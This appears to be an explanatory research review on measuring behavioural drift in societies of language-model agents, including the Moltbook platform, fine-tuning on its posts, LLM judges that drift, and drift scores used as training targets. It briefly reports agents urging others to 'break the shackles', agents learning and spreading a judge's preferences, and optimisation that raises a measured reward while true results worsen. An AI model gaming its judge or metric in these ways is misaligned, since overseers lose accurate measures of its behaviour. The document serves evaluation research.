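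Six cases are also weak evidence about a site with hundreds of thousands of posts. Brach and colleagues filtered 2.7 million pieces of text from Moltbook's first 12 days and found 48 strings that looked like API keys. Even one leaked key can do serious damage, but such posts were rare. The call to "break the shackles" came from WinWard, which is hardly a typical agent. Li and colleagues list it as the second most active commenter, with 164,272 comments in under two weeks, or about one every six seconds.

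Moltbook isn't isolated either, although Wang and colleagues describe it as closed. Owners configure and prompt the agents, and for a time people could post as agents. The theory also assumes that agents retrain on one another's posts, which Moltbook's agents don't do. Even a clear decline in safety on Moltbook therefore wouldn't confirm or refute the impossibility argument.

Researchers could still measure whether safety declined by randomly sampling dangerous requests from each week and counting how many agents refused. They would need to follow the same agents throughout. Li's timing study cites a 43% fall in positive sentiment over the first three days, but the number of agents taking part in comment threads grew from 19 to more than 3,000 in that time. Sentiment may have fallen because new agents joined.

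### Training a model on Moltbook posts

Moltbook could also affect models that never interact with it, if developers train them on its posts. To test this, Brach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. They used three strengths of training, from one pass through the posts to three passes with more adjustable weights. As a control, they repeated the experiment with the same number of Reddit posts.

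They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, counting how often the model preferred the one correct answer. An LLM judge also rated how well the model's answers to open questions fitted human values, on a scale from 1 to 100:

| Strength of training | Truthfulness, Moltbook | Truthfulness, Reddit | Alignment, Moltbook | Alignment, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% | 93.1 | 93.1 |
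| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% | 92.5 | 86.9 |

Training on Moltbook halved the model's truthfulness, but training on Reddit, the control, lowered it about as much, so the experiment doesn't show that the drop came from agents having written the text. After the strongest training, the model lost 17.9 points with Moltbook and 15.2 with Reddit. The 2.7-point difference could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. After the weakest training, the Reddit model was less truthful, and across all three strengths the averages are 21.0% for Moltbook and 21.2% for Reddit.

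The control shows that most of the harm from training on Moltbook's text isn't specific to text written by agents. One likely cause is that training on any raw forum posts makes a model write like a forum user and undoes some of the earlier training that made it a careful assistant. A second control with plain factual text, such as encyclopedia articles, would show whether forum posts are the problem or whether this kind of fine-tuning always lowers the score.

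The comparison could also have missed a real difference. Guessing would score a little over 20% on this version of TruthfulQA, and all the retrained models scored close to that, so the test could hardly show whether one kind of text did more harm. Brach and colleagues also matched the datasets by number of posts, not by length. Moltbook posts average 3,383 characters, so if the Reddit posts were shorter, the Moltbook models trained on more text. That would tend to exaggerate the harm from Moltbook and would make the small gap more reassuring.

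The alignment scores are harder to interpret. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline with Moltbook, but the score almost returned to its original level after the strongest training. The two lowest scores, 80.0 and 75.0, have margins of error of about 15 and 17 points.

Moltbook would also make up a much smaller share of a developer's training data. Its posts contain about 23 million words, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so they would be roughly one part in 650,000 of a training set that size. Fine-tuning only on Moltbook is closer to a worst case than to training on a web crawl that includes the site.

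### Tracing public text into later models

To confirm that public text has altered a later model, a developer has to trace a particular behaviour to a particular source. Anthropic could do this when an early version of Claude Opus 4 treated Jones Foods as a real company, because the name came from a distinctive fictional scenario in published transcripts. Anthropic would have found it much harder to identify the transcripts as the cause if they had only made the model slightly more suspicious or agreeable.

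To check whether Moltbook posts had entered a later model's training data, researchers could ask the model, without web access, to complete an mbc-20 minting post, since that format probably appears in few other places. The name of the invented religion, Crustafarianism, would be a poorer test because many people wrote about it elsewhere. Completing the minting post correctly would suggest that the model had trained on Moltbook posts, but not that they had changed its behavior. To test for a change in behavior, a developer would need to train two copies of a model, one with the posts and one without.

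Developers can block Moltbook's web address to keep its text out of the data they crawl, but public datasets also contain copies. Feng and colleagues drew on ten of these datasets, and Brach and colleagues have released another. Brach and colleagues recommend treating text from such platforms like other unfiltered social media, with extra checks for leaked passwords and for links that lead crawlers back to the same site. Over 12 days, Moltbook posts linked to Moltbook more than 13,000 times, more often than to any other website.

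## How to measure drift and tell it from other changes

A society's scores can change because its agents changed, because their tasks or their judge changed, or by chance. To find out whether a feedback loop is responsible, an evaluator can follow four steps:

1. Fix a baseline by running the system several times before anything has had time to build up.
2. Choose measures for single agents and for the group.
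3. Repeat the same measurements on a schedule.
4. Run controls that switch off one part of the loop at a time.

### Fix a baseline

Agents' scores vary between runs even when nobody changes anything. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes seven runs of one unchanged financial research agent on the same 18 questions with the same judge. The agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria, a range of 12 percentage points. Yet the agent's automated improvement loop would accept a change that raised the pass rate by one percentage point in a single run.

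On a separate set of questions, three runs met 54, 56 and 61 of 90 criteria, a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. A difference between one early run and one late run would therefore have to exceed roughly 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. Averaging nine runs at each date would lower that threshold to about 4 points.

The baseline should record what the agents do rather than what they were instructed to do, because more than half of the agents in Atif and colleagues' study never expressed their assigned values.

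### Measure the agents and the group separately

Let P be the share of cases in which an agent takes each possible action at baseline, and Q the shares at a later date. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ Q) is infinite if the agent has stopped taking one of the actions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

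With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two action distributions is 0 when they are identical and ln 2 (about 0.69) when they have no action in common. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) uses it to compare the strategies that agents learn.

Suppose an agent at first grants 50% of refund requests, refuses 40% and passes 10% to a person. Later it grants 70%, refuses 30% and passes on none. The divergence is 0.047, which looks small even though the agent has stopped asking for help. An evaluator should therefore report the shares as well as the divergence.

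The divergence can't be negative, so random variation makes it positive on average even when the agent hasn't changed. With k possible actions and n cases at each date, that average is about (k − 1)/(4n). For three actions and 20 cases, it is 0.025, half the value in the example. With 100 cases, it is 0.005.

For the variety within a group, an evaluator can use the variance if the agents' positions lie on a scale. If they choose among actions, the average divergence over all pairs of agents does the same job:

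V = average of JSD(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) over all pairs of agents i and j

Suppose four agents each grant half of their requests. A month later, two grant everything and two refuse everything:

| Measure | Start | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's distance from its own baseline | 0 | 0.22 |
| The group's distance from its baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Variety within the group (V) | 0 | 0.46 |

The group still grants half of all requests, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall rate would miss that the outcome now depends on which agent a customer gets.

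Evaluators should report the average position alongside either measure of variety, because a group can lose variety by moving to one side. In 53 of Fadel and colleagues' runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single score for all of this, the Agent Stability Index. It combines twelve measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable:

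| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of the reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose; in what order; with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | How often the agents agree; how many messages a handover takes; how well they keep to their roles |
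| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers; new kinds of error; how often people have to intervene |

The index averages the three measures in each group and adds up the weighted averages. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and later scores cover rolling windows of 50 interactions.

Rath reports that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and that task success fell by 42%. Both figures, like all 847 workflows in the paper, come from a simulation framework, so they reflect its assumptions and don't show how often or how soon real agents drift, or how much their task success falls. The paper makes this less clear by referring to "our data" from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) repeats both figures and treats Rath's use of the Kullback–Leibler divergence as validation of its own approach,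 but the use of the same formula in two papers isn't evidence about how agents behave.

The median also depends on the threshold. Rath's formal rule counts drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row, but the median of 73 uses a threshold of 0.85. In the simulation, the index starts at around 0.94 and at first falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions. At that rate, it would reach 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75 after about 119. A quarter of the simulated workflows had drifted by interaction 52, but a window that ends there includes 18 of the 20 baseline interactions, so the index partly compared the baseline with itself.

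The weights cause a more practical problem, because the rate of human intervention counts for only a third of 0.20, or less than 7% of the total. If people had to correct every action but the other eleven measures stayed perfect, the index would be 0.93, well above either threshold. The index also falls when agents find a better tool or write shorter answers. The twelve measures are a useful checklist, but an operator would learn more from graphing each one separately than from their weighted sum.

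### Repeat the measurements

Testing agents only at the start and end can miss most of what happened in between. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), drift towards the extremist agents' views grew steadily over five rounds in a financial-crisis scenario. In an epidemic scenario, over 96% of the drift appeared in the first round. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents drifted almost as far as other models in the first round, then mostly moved back. The non-extremist agents' drift fell from 2.5 to 0.7, so the final score alone would have made them look resistant from the start.

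How often to test depends on how fast the system changes and what testing costs. *Reliability of AI Agents* derives a simple rule. If a round of testing costs c, and each week without a test adds g to the weekly cost of acting on outdated information, the cheapest interval is approximately

√(2c/g) weeks

With c = $800 and g = $100, that is every four weeks. A system that drifts four times as fast needs tests twice as often. In that study, results for the job-interviewing agent stopped being informative after about five weeks, although this estimate is imprecise and rests on a few sudden changes.

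Every test for drift is another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) re-ran a standard significance test each time a new observation arrived, and it raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. In Li's alternative, the evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, on terms that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks.

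### Controls and what each one rules out

Each control removes one possible cause. If the change appears in the control too, the part that the evaluator removed can't be the whole explanation:

| Control | Likely cause if the change appears here too |
|---|---|
| A copy with learning switched off, on the same tasks | Different tasks, a change in the model or tools, or chance |
| Agents kept alone, with the same number of model calls | A longer history, or the model's own tendencies |
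| Recorded messages from another run in place of a live partner | The text itself, without any back-and-forth |
| Fresh partners that share no history with the agent | A change in the agent, not a private habit of the pair |
| Memory cleared | Changed weights or instructions, or behaviour that was there from the start |
| Human-written data of the same kind and amount | Any text of that kind, whoever wrote it |

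The copy with learning switched off is a fair control only if the evaluator doesn't use that copy's results to choose the tests. Das and colleagues did use them this way in their search for failures. Clearing the memory works best one store at a time, since Tallam's agent stayed decisive even after its self-description was restored.

Keeping agents alone needs particular care, as an experiment by Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, shows. Eight copies of one Qwen model received private briefs and discussed how to divide a budget for 30 rounds. Before and after, they answered a ten-item personality questionnaire that had nothing to do with the budget. The researchers added up the absolute changes in five trait scores:

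| Condition | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Brief, then private writing with as many model calls as the conversation | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief, then conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise the gap of about 0.9 between the first and last rows, which is very unlikely to be chance. Agents that only wrote to themselves showed about three-quarters of this gap, and the remaining 0.2 could easily be chance in both scenarios. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from having a long history, and the evidence that partners matter is weak. Comparing only with idle agents would not have shown this.

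The first row also shows how much the measure varies without any conversation. Those agents scored 0.7 because the model chose its answers partly at random. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the randomness switched off, they scored exactly 0, and the gaps between them and the agents that had talked grew to 1.2 and 1.1.

Replacing a partner's message with dummy text separates the effect of what the message says from the effect of receiving any text. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) did this in a game where agents could switch strategies. With Qwen, a real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 21 points more than dummy text presented as a partner's message did. With Falcon, real messages and plain dummy text had nearly the same effect (4.4 and 4.8 points), so what the partner wrote made little difference. Pairing agents with new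 partners instead tests whether the original two have developed a private code, as Lazaridou and colleagues' speaker and listener did.

Human data can serve as a control for training, as in the comparison of Moltbook with Reddit, or as a baseline for normal change. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares 30 independent runs of a simulated forum with 30 separate 30-day periods on Voat, a human forum. With this many samples, an evaluator can check whether the simulation differs from Voat by more than Voat varies from month to month.

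### When the judge changes

If an operator replaces an LLM judge with a newer version, scores can change although the agents haven't. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. They distinguish three problems:

| What changes | What the evaluator sees | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | All scores shift, but the ranking stays the same | Convert the old scores |
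| Order | Items change places | Score the old outputs again |
| Resolution | Nearly everything gets the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The new Qwen version was mainly more lenient. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. In a drift study, this would make the agents look as if they had suddenly become alike. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples are enough to identify the problem. An evaluator who stores every output can also re-score the whole history with one judge.

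An evaluator may change without notice, or only seem to change. Liu had agents adapt to an evaluator's preferences and measured how far habits learned on one kind of task carried over to another. With GPT-4o as evaluator, the carryover score averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June. An exact zero in eight runs that involve random choices suggests that the agents' preferences weren't updating at all, which could be a technical fault. Liu also found strong effects again later in June, using the same named version of GPT-4o through a different service. Both findings cast doubt on Liu's claim that a silent update is "the only plausible explanation". Repeating a surprising result through a second service is an easy way to catch faults like this.

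A fixed judge can become less accurate as the agents change. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people when the cases it scores change. Suppose two versions of an agent each succeed on 50% of tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of each version's successes. It also accepts 20% of the old version's failures and 30% of the new version's, perhaps because the new failures look more polished. The measured success rate then rises from 55% to 60%, although the true rate is still 50%.

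In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) found this pattern in coding agents, whose work can be checked by running tests. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted code that had failed the tests. Correcting for the judges' errors measured on an old version of the agent raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In the example above, the same correction would estimate the new version's success rate at 57% instead of 50%, increasing the error from 5 points to 7.

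An evaluator needs two checks because the judge's scoring can change over time and the judge can also misjudge new kinds of output. To detect the first problem, Yitao Li uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs that people have scored and that the judge re-scores regularly. The agents can't affect these outputs, so a change in the scores must come from the judge. In 60 out of 60 runs, this method correctly identified the judge as the cause after a version change. To detect the second, people have to score a sample of the agents' current work or check it against a record of events, as in Emergence World's audit of lies.

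It is less clear whether judges favour models from their own family. In *GAUGE* (2026), a judge based on Claude Opus 4.8 gave Claude agents an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT-5.5 judge, although the two judges ranked the agents similarly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that such comparisons can confuse bias with real differences in quality. A constant bonus would cancel out when an evaluator compares the same agents at two dates, but it would distort a comparison between societies built on different models. If agents gradually picked up the judge's style, the bonus could grow and look like drift. Using judges from two families would help detect both problems.

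### Tests that enter the loop

A test can change the agents it measures. If an agent's answers to a questionnaire stay in its context or memory, it may later try to be consistent with them. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) avoids this by asking survey questions as side queries. The agent can see its full history when it answers, but the software doesn't add the question or the answer to that history. Another option is to copy the society, test the copy and then delete it.

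Scores need the same separation. Das and colleagues let their agents see feedback on task completion but never the safety scores, so the agents couldn't adapt to the safety scores. Agents that see a judge's scores can learn its preferences and pass them on. *Memory Contagion* (2026) describes an agent that learns to write long answers because its evaluator prefers them, and stores those answers in a shared memory. A later agent that retrieves them may also write long answers, even if its own evaluator doesn't prefer them. The paper found that this doesn't happen in every system.

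Two of the three methods that Fadel and colleagues tested for preserving variety used the same scoring model that later measured the results, so, as they acknowledge, the gains are not independent of the scorer. Measuring the results with a different model would be more convincing.

### Why the society is the unit of analysis

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in one run. The run is one experimental unit observed a million times, because all the packets share the same starting conditions. Agents in one society likewise share a history.

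The within-world correlation ρ measures how much more alike two agents from the same world are than two from different worlds. With N agents in total and m in each world, they carry as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Five worlds of ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 give 50/5.5, or about nine. The table shows what happens if the evaluator adds agents or worlds:

| Correlation | 5 worlds of 10 agents | 5 worlds of 100 agents | 10 worlds of 10 agents |
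|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 46 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten times as many agents per world add almost nothing, but twice as many worlds double the information.

The correlation can be much lower than 0.5. Zheng and colleagues estimated values between −0.08 and 0.13 for their questionnaire, so their eight agents provided at least as much information as four independent ones. At the other extreme, every group in the naming game agreed on one letter. For the question of which letter wins, the correlation is 1 and a group of 24 agents provides one observation. An evaluator doesn't know the correlation in advance, so it is safest to calculate one result per society and compare those.

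This makes very small experiments uninformative. With three societies in each of two conditions, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if every result in one condition exceeds every result in the other, an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.10. With four societies per condition, the p-value can be as low as 0.03.

### Early warning

Researchers who study lakes, fisheries and the climate look for signs that a system is close to a sudden change. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) explains the main one, critical slowing down: near a tipping point, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. If x is the distance from the usual state,

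x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + noise

and a approaches 1 near the tipping point. Successive measurements then become more alike, and the variance, which is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), grows. It roughly quadruples when a rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

*Human Values Matter* (2026) applies this to communities of language-model agents that share resources. The correlation between successive measurements was 0.985 under one set of values and 0.958 under another. Taken at face value, these figures mean half of a disturbance would remain after 46 rounds in the first case and 16 in the second. A steady trend would also push the correlation towards 1, so an evaluator has to remove any trend before calculating it.

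It isn't clear that such signals would give operators a useful warning. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method failed when applied to honey bee colonies that were collapsing. Some changes in agents also have no gradual build-up to detect. For example, Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent changed suddenly after a single good rating. In cases like this, reviewing new memories as the agent writes them would be more useful.

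A more direct method is to disturb the system on purpose. Each week, an evaluator could copy the society, add a few agents with unusual views to the copy, and measure how long their influence lasts. If it lasts longer each time, the society is becoming easier to sway.

### When a drift score becomes a training target

Once developers can measure drift, they can train agents to reduce it. *Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective* (Park, Kang and Kwon, ICML 2026) describes a system called DriCo that does this. Its agents cook together in a video game, and each sees only part of the kitchen. A coordinator combines their information into a shared context. The researchers train it to prefer contexts that lead to less coordination drift, in which the agents' separate decisions gradually stop fitting together. The researchers report better stability and less drift.

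This may well be a real improvement, but a lower drift score is weaker evidence once a system has trained on it. Jiapeng Li cites earlier research in which optimising a model against a fixed reward model eventually made the true results worse while the measured reward kept rising. A system can also improve its drift score in unhelpful ways. An agent that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly stable, and a group that always follows its coordinator never disagrees, so both could score better on the Agent Stability Index than a team that adapts to new tasks.

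For a system like DriCo, the number of correct dishes served in unfamiliar kitchens would be a better test than the drift score. More generally, developers could keep at least one measure of drift out of both training and the choice between versions, since repeatedly selecting versions by a measure has a similar effect to training on it. If the score used in training improves but the reserved one does not, the agents have probably learned to score well on the first measure without becoming more stable.
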